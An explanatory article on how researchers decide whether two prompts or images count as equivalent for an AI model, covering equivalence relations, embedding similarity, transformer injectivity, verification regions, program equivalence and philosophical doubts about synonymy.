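# How to check that two prompts or two images mean the same thing to people and to AI models

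## What an invariance class is and why sameness of meaning has to be checked

An invariance class is a set of inputs to an AI model that someone treats as the same for a stated purpose. The inputs can be images or prompts (the texts people give to a language model). Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model gets from input to output, constantly use such sets, often without naming them. They reword a question several ways, run the model on each wording, and check whether the answers agree or whether the same parts of the model respond. This comparison is informative only if all the wordings mean the same thing.

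Researchers have to rely on evidence to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, because no known procedure can decide it with certainty. This evidence includes human ratings, the outputs of other models, and distances between a model's internal states. Different kinds of evidence support different claims about sameness, and a few definitions from mathematics help to distinguish those claims.

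### Invariance and equivalence relations

A function f is invariant under a set of transformations if applying any of them to an input leaves the output unchanged, that is, if f(g(x)) = f(x) for every transformation g in the set and every input x. For example, the absolute value is invariant under flipping the sign of a number z, because |−z| = |z|.

For a language model, f maps a prompt to an answer, and g might turn an active sentence into a passive one. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) defines an invariance mapping on prompts as a transformation that preserves the outputs of an ideal model. "Preserves" could mean keeping the same string, meaning, answer, or distribution over answers (how often each answer comes up when one asks repeatedly). A model that replies "4 g" to one wording and "4,000 milligrams" to another passes if only the answers must match, but fails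 if the strings must match. Since nobody has an ideal model, in practice a person or another model must decide which transformations qualify.

An equivalence relation on inputs is reflexive (every input is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x) and transitive (if x is equivalent to y, and y to z, then x is equivalent to z). Any such relation divides the inputs into classes that don't overlap. If an input z were in both the class of x and the class of y, then x would be equivalent to z and z to y, so by transitivity x would be equivalent to y, and the two classes would be the same. Reflexivity ensures that every input belongs to a class. Transitivity is the property that practical rules tend to lack, because when a rule only requires inputs to be "close enough", many small differences can add up to a large one.

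One way to build such a relation is to call two inputs equivalent whenever f gives them the same output. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses the standard term "fiber" for the set of all inputs that share an output. Another way is to call two inputs equivalent whenever some transformation g turns one into the other. This requires the set of transformations to be a group, which means it contains the transformation that does nothing, an inverse for every transformation, and the result of doing any two in sequence. If f is invariant, every class built from the transformations lies inside a fiber, but the fiber may be far bigger. Invariance alone is no sign of a good model, because a model that replies "yes" to everything is invariant under every transformation, and its single fiber contains every prompt.

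### Three questions about paracetamol

"What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" and "How much paracetamol may an adult take in a day?" are two ways of asking for the same fact. A leaflet from NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, puts the limit at 4,000 mg, or eight 500 mg tablets. "How much paracetamol may an adult take at once?" has a different answer, 1,000 mg or two tablets. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* gives the same limits for 500 mg tablets, requires at least four hours between doses, and warns that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need less.

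A method that counted shared words would pair two questions that must stay apart. "How much paracetamol may an adult take in a day?" shares seven of its ten words with the question about taking the drug at once, but only three ("paracetamol", "an" and "adult") with the question about the maximum daily dose.

Putting the "in a day" and "at once" questions into one class is a false merge, which joins inputs with different meanings. In a system that reuses stored answers, this error could lead someone to swallow eight tablets together. Putting the "maximum daily dose" and "in a day" questions into separate classes is a false split, which separates inputs with the same meaning. In research, a false merge makes a model look inconsistent when it correctly gives two different answers, and robust when it wrongly gives one. If there is a false split, the researcher never compares the two wordings,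 so any real inconsistency between the answers goes unnoticed.

A test has to measure both false splits and false merges, because a method can avoid all false splits by merging everything, or all false merges by merging nothing. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures both for models that match captions to pictures. It holds the image fixed and either paraphrases the caption or changes it to make it false. EVA02-CLIP and the large OpenCLIP models gave paraphrases steady scores and rejected the false captions. Scores from the SigLIP family varied more across paraphrases, and these models sometimes scored a false caption higher than the human-written one.

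Pairs like the paracetamol questions also exist in real data. McCreery, Katariya and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions*, gave doctors 1,524 questions that patients had posted online. For each question, a doctor wrote a rewording that kept the intent but changed the syntax as much as possible, and a look-alike that reused the key words but for which the original answer would be wrong or irrelevant. When other doctors labelled 836 of the resulting pairs, their labels matched the intended ones 87.6% of the time, so trained people disagreed on about one pair in eight. The pairs were designed to be hard, so the rate may differ for ordinary questions, but it shows that even experts don't always recognise whether two questions mean the same thing.

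McCreery and colleagues treat two questions as similar if the answer to one also answers the other. One of their "similar" pairs joins a general question about how long to wait after an antibiotic before drinking alcohol with a question from someone who took a last dose of azithromycin that morning and has a party in the evening. A full answer to the general question would also answer the specific one, but a plain yes or no to the specific one would not give the number of hours to wait. The criterion can therefore hold in one direction and fail in the other, so it is not an equivalence relation. It is still useful for a medical help page, which only has to get a good answer to the person asking.

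### A photograph and its mirror image

The definition of an invariance class has to include a purpose, because two images can be equivalent for one question and different for another. For example, suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a road sign with an arrow pointing left. The photograph and its mirror image are equivalent for the question "Is there a dog?" but not for "Which way does the arrow point?", because the correct answer changes from left to right. The same goes for text. All three paracetamol questions belong together if the purpose is to sort messages by topic.

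Flipping the image of the arrow swaps the right answer between "left" and "right". Mathematicians call this kind of predictable change equivariance, and the proper test of a model on such a question is whether its answer swaps too. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) includes a test of this kind, on 383 left-right questions from a benchmark called CV-Bench. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text, gave the same answer to the image and its mirror image on 46.0% of the questions, mostly because it answered "left" both times. In each of these cases, one of the two answers must be wrong. Sorting images into classes by this model's answers would therefore group together many images that a person, asked the same question, would keep apart.

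### Layers, activations and embeddings

Some evidence about sameness of meaning comes from the numbers a neural network computes internally. A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers; an image model starts from pixels or small patches of the picture. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, write this process as a recursion. The input is a(0) = x, each layer computes a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)), and the last layer's result, a(L), is the output. The numbers a(l) are called the activations at layer l.

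An embedding is a single list of numbers by which a model represents a whole text or image. To compare two embeddings, researchers usually take their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is 1, because the two point the same way and their lengths don't affect the result. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0.

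Real embeddings are longer. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) used an OpenAI model to turn each medical question into 1,024 numbers. To check that its own questions were new, it averaged the cosine similarity of every pair of questions across two collections. This is a reasonable way to compare collections, but the average can stay low even when a few questions are near copies of each other.

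The formula does not tie the angle to meaning. Two texts are close if the model's training placed them close. A question about how much paracetamol to take in a day and one about how much to take at once share the drug, the patient and the topic, so they may well have a high similarity even though they mean different things.

### Equivalence in meaning, in output and in representation

Two inputs can be equivalent in three ways. They are equivalent in meaning if they mean the same to competent people for a stated purpose. They are equivalent in output if a model gives them the same answer, or the same distribution over answers. They are equivalent in representation if the model's internal states for them match exactly or within a stated tolerance. Only the last two depend on the particular model, and they can change with its next version.

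In general, none of these relations implies another, so measuring the easiest one doesn't establish the others. Two prompts can have the same meaning but get different outputs. Acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol, so a question keeps its meaning when one name replaces the other, but a model that had learned only one of the names could answer one version and fail on the other. Prompts with different meanings can also get the same output, as when a model answers "yes" to both "Is seven a prime number?" and "Is Paris in France?"

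In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tried to measure how much a model's output can change while meaning stays fixed. They assume an equivalence relation over strings, "means the same as", and require a model's confidence to be equal for all prompts in an equivalence class. For each of 1,500 facts, they asked a Qwen reasoning model a question in two wordings, sampled 16 answers to each, and took the share of samples that agreed as the model's confidence. Confidence differed between the two wordings by 0.163 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

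Matta and colleagues attribute the average gap of 0.163 to sampling separately for each prompt, and they took only sixteen samples per prompt. If a model gives its leading answer half the time, two batches of sixteen from the same wording will differ by about 0.14 on average through chance alone. Chance accounts for much less when the model is nearly certain of its answer. So wording probably causes some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the average.

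A model can also give the same answer to two inputs that it represents differently, as the questions about seven and Paris suggest. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a similar fact about whole networks. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies changes a network's internals but leaves the function it computes exactly the same. This result compares two networks on the same inputs, whereas an invariance class compares two inputs in the same network, but in both cases matching answers don't show that the internals match.

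If two inputs produce exactly the same complete state at some layer, everything the model computes from that state, including the output, is also the same. Exact matches between different inputs are rare, so researchers treat states as matching if they differ by less than a set tolerance. Two such states can still lead to different answers, because later layers can magnify a small difference. The answers can also differ if the comparison covers only part of the state. In the left–right study, mirroring only the internal codes for horizontal position, with every pixel unchanged, altered 83.3–95.4% of the left–right answers on the items that the paper classed as geometrically consistent, but only 4.4–7.8% of the up–down answers. Averaging activations over position before comparing them could remove the information that the left–right answer depends on.

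Two wordings with the same meaning enter a model as different numbers. Later layers may represent them alike, but this has to be tested for each model and each layer. A model can also represent two inputs alike when people see a difference between them. For example, a model trained only to detect dogs doesn't need to encode an arrow in the image. Even when two inputs produce the same internal state, showing that the model uses that state requires a causal test, in which the researcher alters the state and checks whether the output changes.

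The choice of tolerance affects the result, and so does the choice of which internal differences to ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a claim about how a model represents a concept must state which transformations of the internal numbers change only the description. If the claim allows too many transformations, few properties of the representation stay the same under all of them, but with too few, accidents of the coordinate system can be mistaken for properties of the representation.

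### Interpretability as a set of symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make the most explicit case for putting invariance at the centre of interpretability. They argue that existing definitions of interpretability give no way to test whether a model is interpretable, and they propose to define it by four symmetries, which are transformations that preserve some structure. Inference equivariance requires that a user can correctly predict the model's outputs. Structural invariance requires that the model belong to a family the user can reason about, such as linear models for someone who understands linear relationships. The two symmetries relevant to invariance classes are information invariance and concept-closure invariance.

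Confirming that a user can predict a model on every input would require checking every input, and there are 2^100, or about 10^30, black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. Information invariance avoids this by replacing the input X with a much smaller summary Z that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. Formally, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that once Z is known, X carries no further information about Y. In the simplest case, each value of Z defines an invariance class, the set of all inputs with that summary. A summary for telling cats from dogs can discard the brightness of an individual pixel and the direction the photograph faces, but a summary for telling which way an arrow points must keep the direction.

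Concept-closure invariance applies to words. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a set of words paired with a set of objects, where the objects are all those that the words describe and the words are all those that fit every object. A translation is sound if it keeps the objects the same. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because both words describe the same objects, but translating it as "un", the French for "a" or "one", is not. This gives a clear test for a false merge between words, but only after someone has decided which objects are black.

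Joshi and colleagues replied in February 2026. They regard the symmetry account as a complement to their own causal one, and they raise two objections. The first is that it does not fully specify how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. If an explanation of a model's behaviour changes when a researcher rewords the prompt, a symmetry has failed, but the researcher cannot tell from the framework which use of the explanation will now go wrong, or how badly. The second is a streetlight effect, in which a search confined to symmetries that humans can interpret may miss structure that affects the model's behaviour but matches no human concept. This is a serious worry for invariance classes, because if people draw a class across a distinction that the model relies on, its uneven behaviour within the class will look like noise.

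*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the framework, partly answers the objection about failures. It reduces the symmetries to three and turns each into a measurable quantity. One of the three requires the output to stay the same when a change to the input leaves every shared concept unchanged. The paper's example is an apple turned upside down. The apple is as round as before, so a model that judges by roundness should give the same output. The class depends on the vocabulary of concepts, so adding "upright" would put the upright and upside-down apples in different classes.

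They also tested whether models share the human concept "red". They made copies of an image of a handwritten digit with steadily increasing redness and compared the copies in pairs. For CLIP, which embeds images and texts in a common space, they measured how well each image matched the word "red". They asked Moondream2 and Qwen2 directly which of two images was redder. The three models mostly disagreed with one another and were far from the true order, and the answers from Moondream2 and Qwen2 could depend on which image came first. Yet they recovered the true order perfectly when they ignored the models' answers and used Moondream2's image encoder to match each test image to the nearest of a series of ordered examples.

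That result links a broken symmetry to a failure in automatic concept labelling, which researchers already use such models to do. The demonstration is narrow, with one colour and an artificial series of images, and it doesn't answer the streetlight objection. The experimenters also knew the right order in advance because they set the amount of red themselves. Studies of meaning lack this advantage, since nobody can adjust the meaning of a sentence by a known amount.

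## What theory says about sameness in representation space

The strictest way to group prompts by a model's internal states is to put two prompts in the same class only if they produce exactly the same state. This rule gives a true equivalence relation without a tolerance threshold or a judge. But it is useless for finding prompts that mean the same thing, because a language model almost never produces the same state for two different prompts.

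### Exact equality between prompts

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer gives different final activations at the last token for different prompts. Most current language models use this design. The probability is over the random parameters with which training starts, and "injective", or one-to-one, means that different inputs always give different outputs. The proof concerns the last token because the model reads a prompt from left to right, so its activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the activations at the last token can reflect the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from them.

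A transformer can keep different prompts apart even though some of its parts merge inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers before rescaling it, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that prompts supply only a restricted set of lists, and a model can keep all of those apart even though it is not one-to-one on arbitrary lists.

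The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the model's parameters θ as the variable. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state for prompt s, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between the two states. The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. Each component of the transformer is real-analytic, which means that near every point a convergent power series describes it exactly. Combining such functions by addition, multiplication or composition gives another real-analytic function, so h is real-analytic too.

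A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Finding one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except the token and position embeddings. If they differ earlier, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) can copy the first mismatched token to the end. The parameters that make these two prompts collide therefore have measure zero. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the sets for all pairs of prompts still have measure zero when combined, so random starting parameters avoid every collision with probability one.

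Training could undo this if it moved many different parameter settings onto a single colliding one. For example, gradient descent on the toy loss θ²/2 with a step size of 1 sends every θ to θ − θ = 0 in one step. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this doesn't happen when a transformer is trained with step sizes between 0 and 1. The determinant of the step's derivative measures how much the step scales small volumes. It is real-analytic and not identically zero, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Elsewhere, a step can bend or shrink a region of parameters but can't flatten it to zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps.

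The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite prompt length and real-analytic activation functions. The last assumption is realistic, since all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, use such functions. Someone could still deliberately create a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but notes that the proof doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision training. Rounding also guarantees that some long prompts share the same last-token state. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a last-token state of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per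 number, the state can take at most 2^65,536 values, fewer than the roughly 2^67,900 possible prompts of 4,000 tokens. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and the count doesn't show which ones collide, so testing is needed to find out whether ordinary prompts do.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of text and a collection of Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 10⁻⁶ and found none in any model or layer. For four of the models, the closest pair was this far apart:

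| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The models use different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Even the smallest distance is a thousand times the threshold.

In a more targeted search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3-1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Some of the closest pairs for Llama and Mistral, which they also read, were mostly near-identical pieces of Python code, one of which had a few extra line breaks at the end. We can infer from this that even trivial formatting changes alter the state. We can't infer that paraphrases are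 far apart, because a random sample of web text probably contains few of them.

Prompts that lead to the same answer also have distinct representations. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia in front of the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was "dog" each time, yet the closest two final states in Llama-3.1-8B were 6.227 apart. If we count only the predicted word as the output, these prompts are equivalent in output but not in representation.

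Even the outputs differ if we compare exact probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to output distributions, with the same caveats about rounding. So any model that meets the assumptions will almost surely give slightly different probabilities for two wordings of the paracetamol question. A test for equivalent outputs has to compare the answers themselves or allow some tolerance in the probabilities.

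An algorithm can also recover the exact wording of a prompt from the model's internal states. SIPIT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses the states at every position in one layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

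Exact equality therefore puts every prompt in its own class. It makes no false merges but every possible false split, because even one extra line break separates two prompts.

### Exact equality between images

Images are different from prompts because they can change gradually. A typical image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and returns an embedding of, say, 768 numbers. If pixel values could vary continuously, any continuous encoder of this kind would have to give some different images the same embedding.

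Suppose f is a continuous function from a plane to a line, and p is a point on a circle around the origin. The difference f(p) − f(−p) changes sign when p moves halfway round the circle, so it is zero somewhere on the way, and there two opposite points have the same value. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem generalises this to higher dimensions. Any continuous function that assigns 768 numbers to each point of a sphere in 769-dimensional space gives some pair of opposite points the same 768 numbers. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, such a sphere fits around any image that isn't at the limit of its pixel values, and the sphere can be as small as we like. So two different images must share the same 768 numbers, but they might look identical to a person.

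Real pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous function can be one-to-one on such a grid. For example, 256x + y gives a different result for every pair of pixel values x and y. For stored images, we therefore have to compare the number of possible images with the number of possible embeddings. There are 256^150,528, or 2^1,204,224, possible images, but an embedding of 768 32-bit numbers can take at most 2^24,576 values. Many images must share an embedding, but almost all possible images are random noise. Only experiments can show whether two recognisable pictures of different things have the same embedding.

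Both arguments also depend on the embedding being small. A common type of vision transformer cuts the picture into 196 patches and keeps 768 numbers for each, or 150,528 in total, as many as in the picture itself. Its inner layers could in principle preserve every detail that the final embedding loses. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether vision transformers are injective.

### Why a similarity threshold does not produce classes

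Exact equality treats every prompt as different from every other, so the usual rule counts two texts as the same if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least some cut-off, such as 0.9. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive.

Take three embeddings, each of length 1:

- A = (0.9, 0.436)
- B = (1, 0)
- C = (0.9, −0.436)

If embeddings A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.62, well below the cut-off. When two neighbouring pairs are each separated by an angle θ, the outer two can be separated by 2θ, and cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1 = 2(0.9)² − 1 = 0.62. In a chain of five embeddings, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the next, the similarity between the first and the last can fall to −0.23.

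Several methods can turn such a relation into classes, but each has a drawback. If we merge everything that a chain of matches connects, A and C end up together although they fail the test. If we require every pair in a class to match, B can join A or C but not both, and the rule doesn't determine which. We could instead choose a central text for each class and admit only texts close to it. To guarantee that any two members match at 0.9, each must then have a similarity of at least √0.95, or about 0.975, to the central text. This excludes texts just below that limit even if they match most of the members.

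A cut-off can still give proper classes if the data fall into tight groups with wide gaps between them. The cut-off has to be larger than the distances within groups and smaller than the distances between them. A researcher can check for transitivity by counting the triples in the data where A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Finding none shows only that the classes are well defined, not that their members mean the same. Choosing the cut-off is a practical problem that needs separate evidence.

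If two states count as the same when their numbers round to the same list, sameness is always transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Von Strauss tried this on the last-token states of Llama-3 and Qwen models, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. No two prompts had the same state after rounding to 8 bits, but a modest number did after rounding to 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

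von Strauss also proves how much distortion a set of states can take. If the closest two states are a distance m apart, moving every state by less than m/2 can't make any two coincide, whereas a shift of m/2 can bring the closest two together at their midpoint. It follows that rounding to multiples of δ is safe whenever δ < m/√d, where d is the number of entries in the state. For the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with m = 0.620 and d = 4,096, any rounding step below about 0.0097 keeps all of Nikolaou and colleagues' 100,000 prompts apart. Coarser rounding may merge some prompts, but it merges whichever states fall in the same cell of the grid, and it splits close neighbours that lie on either side of a boundary. There is no reason to expect the boundaries to follow differences in meaning.

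### What cosine similarity can and cannot show

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are very unlikely to have a cosine similarity as high as 0.3, even though 0.3 sounds low. To see why, choose the coordinates so that one unit vector lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a second, random unit vector is then the second vector's first entry. That entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is zero. The squares of all d entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, which must be 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 768, this is 0.036, and fewer than one random pair in ten million would reach a cosine of 0.2.

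Trained embeddings don't point in random directions, so two texts with a similarity of 0.3 aren't necessarily related in meaning. Suppose half the squared length of every embedding comes from one component that all texts share, and the rest is random. Unrelated texts will then have a similarity of about 0.5. Subtracting the average embedding removes this effect, but a similarity score alone doesn't show how large the effect is, so the score means little without knowing how unrelated texts score in the same model.

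Trained states also vary in fewer independent ways than they have entries. Nikolaou and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Small, whose states have 768 entries, by adding 1,000 different tokens to the end of each of 100 prompts. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the states vary, was between 15.6 and 20.8 in every layer. If embeddings were random directions in a flat space of 17 dimensions, their cosines would have a spread of 0.24, compared with 0.036 in 768 dimensions. The states of ordinary texts probably vary in more ways, because ordinary texts differ in more than their last token. In the same experiment, anisotropy, a measure of how unevenly the states are spread across directions, stayed near or below 0.09 in the first eleven layers and rose to 0.29 in the twelfth. The baseline for a similarity score can therefore depend on the layer as well as the model.

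Even with the right baseline, cosine similarity can hide an important difference in meaning. Suppose 95% of the squared length of an embedding encodes the topic and 5% encodes whether a question is about a single dose or a daily total. Two questions with the same topic and exactly opposite values for the dose part have a similarity of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. They would pass a cut-off of 0.9, even though the dose part is the only one that matters to the person taking the tablets. Cosine similarity weights each component by its contribution to length, which may be quite different from its importance for the purpose at hand.

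The angles can also be partly arbitrary. Suppose a model uses an embedding only by multiplying its entries by a list of weights and adding up the products. If we triple the first entry of every embedding and divide the first weight by three, all the outputs stay the same. But the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), which had a cosine similarity of 0, become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 0.8. The similarity of two embeddings can therefore depend on a change that doesn't affect the model's outputs, which is an example of the problem that *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* raises. If a model computes cosines during training, this rescaling would change them, so its angles are less arbitrary.

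### Certified regions and the embedding gap

A similarity test compares embeddings one pair at a time. Formal verification can instead prove that a classifier gives the same label to every point in a region of embedding space. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, apply this method to a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. Any wording of the question, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", should trigger an honest answer.

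To build a region, Casadio and colleagues take a sentence, generate rewordings by changing characters, words or the whole sentence, and compute the embedding of each. They then enclose the embeddings in a box, which requires only the smallest and largest value in each dimension. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every point, would fit more tightly, but computing it precisely is infeasible in so many dimensions. An upright box can include a lot of empty space. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a line, but the upright box around them has an area of 4. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the box to fit the points more closely.

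A program called a verifier then checks whether any point in the box gets the wrong label. Suppose a classifier labels a point "question about being human" whenever 2x − y is positive, and the box contains all points with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. The lowest value of 2x − y in the box is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so all of its infinitely many points get that label. For a real network, some verifiers calculate such upper and lower bounds layer by layer. They are fast but sometimes return "unknown". Others, such as Marabou, which Casadio and colleagues use, turn the network into a system of linear constraints and search for a counterexample. In principle, these always reach a definite answer.

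A proof shows that the classifier gives the same output across the whole region, which no amount of sampling could show. It doesn't show that the sentences in the region mean the same thing. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. Most points in a region are not the embedding of any sentence, so a proof may cover an enormous number of points but very few sentences that a user could type. The region may also contain sentences with a different meaning. When Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

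Casadio and colleagues propose reporting three measures together. Verifiability is the percentage of regions for which the verifier succeeds. Generalisability measures how well the verified regions capture further, algorithm-generated rewordings. Embedding error measures the problem in the Vicuna example, where a verified region includes sentences with a different meaning.

A tiny ball around a single embedding is easy to verify, but it contains hardly any other sentences, so, like exact equality, it treats sentences with the same meaning as different. Casadio and colleagues found in experiments with such balls that whenever verifiability improved, generalisability got worse. Regions built from rewordings did better on both measures, partly because they were better sized and partly because their shape fitted the sentences more closely. Training the classifier on difficult points from inside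 these regions improved verifiability further.

This method gets all its information about meaning from the rewordings, and the verifier cannot detect a bad one. Casadio and colleagues use human evaluation, cosine similarity and a measure of word overlap to improve the rewordings.

### Programs, where sameness has an exact definition

Sameness can be hard to check even without the vagueness of ordinary language. For computer programs, we can define it precisely: two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every possible input. Yet no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

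No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. This follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program P and input x, whether P ever stops when it runs on x. Given P and x, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and returns 0 once P has finished. A second program, Z, returns 0 immediately. Q and Z are equivalent only if P stops on x, because otherwise Q never returns anything. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends the conclusion to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or all lack.

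The result also applies to some prompts. "What does this program compute?" can be followed by any program, and two such prompts have the same correct answer exactly when their programs are equivalent. So even if everyone agreed on what "the same" meant, no procedure could correctly judge every pair of prompts. Some pairs can still be judged correctly. Compilers translate and optimise programs using changes that provably preserve what a program does, so we know that the versions before and after such a change are equivalent.

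*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on such pairs. The first version of the benchmark has 2,400 pairs in six categories, and half the pairs in each category are equivalent. Each category has its own definition of equivalence, which the prompt includes. For CUDA programs, which run on graphics cards, the definition ignores rounding errors. For assembly programs, only certain outputs have to match. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of all pairs but only 59.0% of the CUDA pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

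The errors on CUDA programs were mostly false splits. o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. Li and colleagues explain that the equivalent programs look very different because the compiler has restructured their loops and memory use. The inequivalent CUDA pairs come from entirely different programs, so a model could score well on them by answering "not equivalent" whenever two programs look different. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues apply random sequences of changes both to pairs of programs that solve the same task and to pairs that don't, which makes this shortcut less reliable. They also find that models struggle.

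Li and colleagues also got o3-mini to make the opposite error. They took a pair of equivalent CUDA programs that it had judged correctly and deleted one line from the second, a command that makes parallel parts of the program wait for each other. Without it, one part can read data before another has finished writing it, so the two programs are no longer equivalent. o3-mini still judged them equivalent, and it did the same when they deleted a different waiting command. After they hinted that such commands were missing, it correctly judged both pairs and explained the fault.

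## People as judges of sameness of meaning

Researchers usually ask people whether two sentences mean the same thing, because ordinary sentences have no exact definition of equivalence. (Programs do, although no algorithm can always apply it.) People's answers depend on how they interpret the question.

In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) defines paraphrases as texts that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. Wahle's examples show that raters can apply this definition differently. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question and "Please pass me the salt" is a request, so raters will judge them different if they think about grammar but the same if they think about what the speaker wants. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" match only if the club is a nightclub. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog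 is sick" can report the same fact, but "chihuahua" and "dog" aren't always interchangeable, since someone who dislikes chihuahuas may love other dogs.

### Doubts about exact synonymy

In "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no two words have exactly the same meaning. "Centaur" and "unicorn" apply to the same things, namely none, yet they differ in meaning. Goodman traced the difference to longer expressions, since "centaur picture" and "unicorn picture" apply to different pictures. On his account, two words have the same meaning only if they apply to the same things and swapping one for the other in a longer expression never changes what that expression applies to.

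No two different words pass this test. For example, "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" name the same drug, so nothing fits the phrase "paracetamol that is not acetaminophen". But the phrase itself is a paracetamol description and not an acetaminophen description. The expressions "paracetamol description" and "acetaminophen description" therefore apply to different things, so the two names differ in meaning. The same construction works for any pair of words.

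One can object that the test detects which words a phrase contains, which has little to do with what they mean. In any case, Goodman concluded only that when people say two terms have the same meaning, they usually mean that the terms are alike enough for the conversation at hand. An invariance class requires only this much similarity. The two drug names are interchangeable in a question about the daily dose, but not in "Is paracetamol the name that American pharmacists use?"

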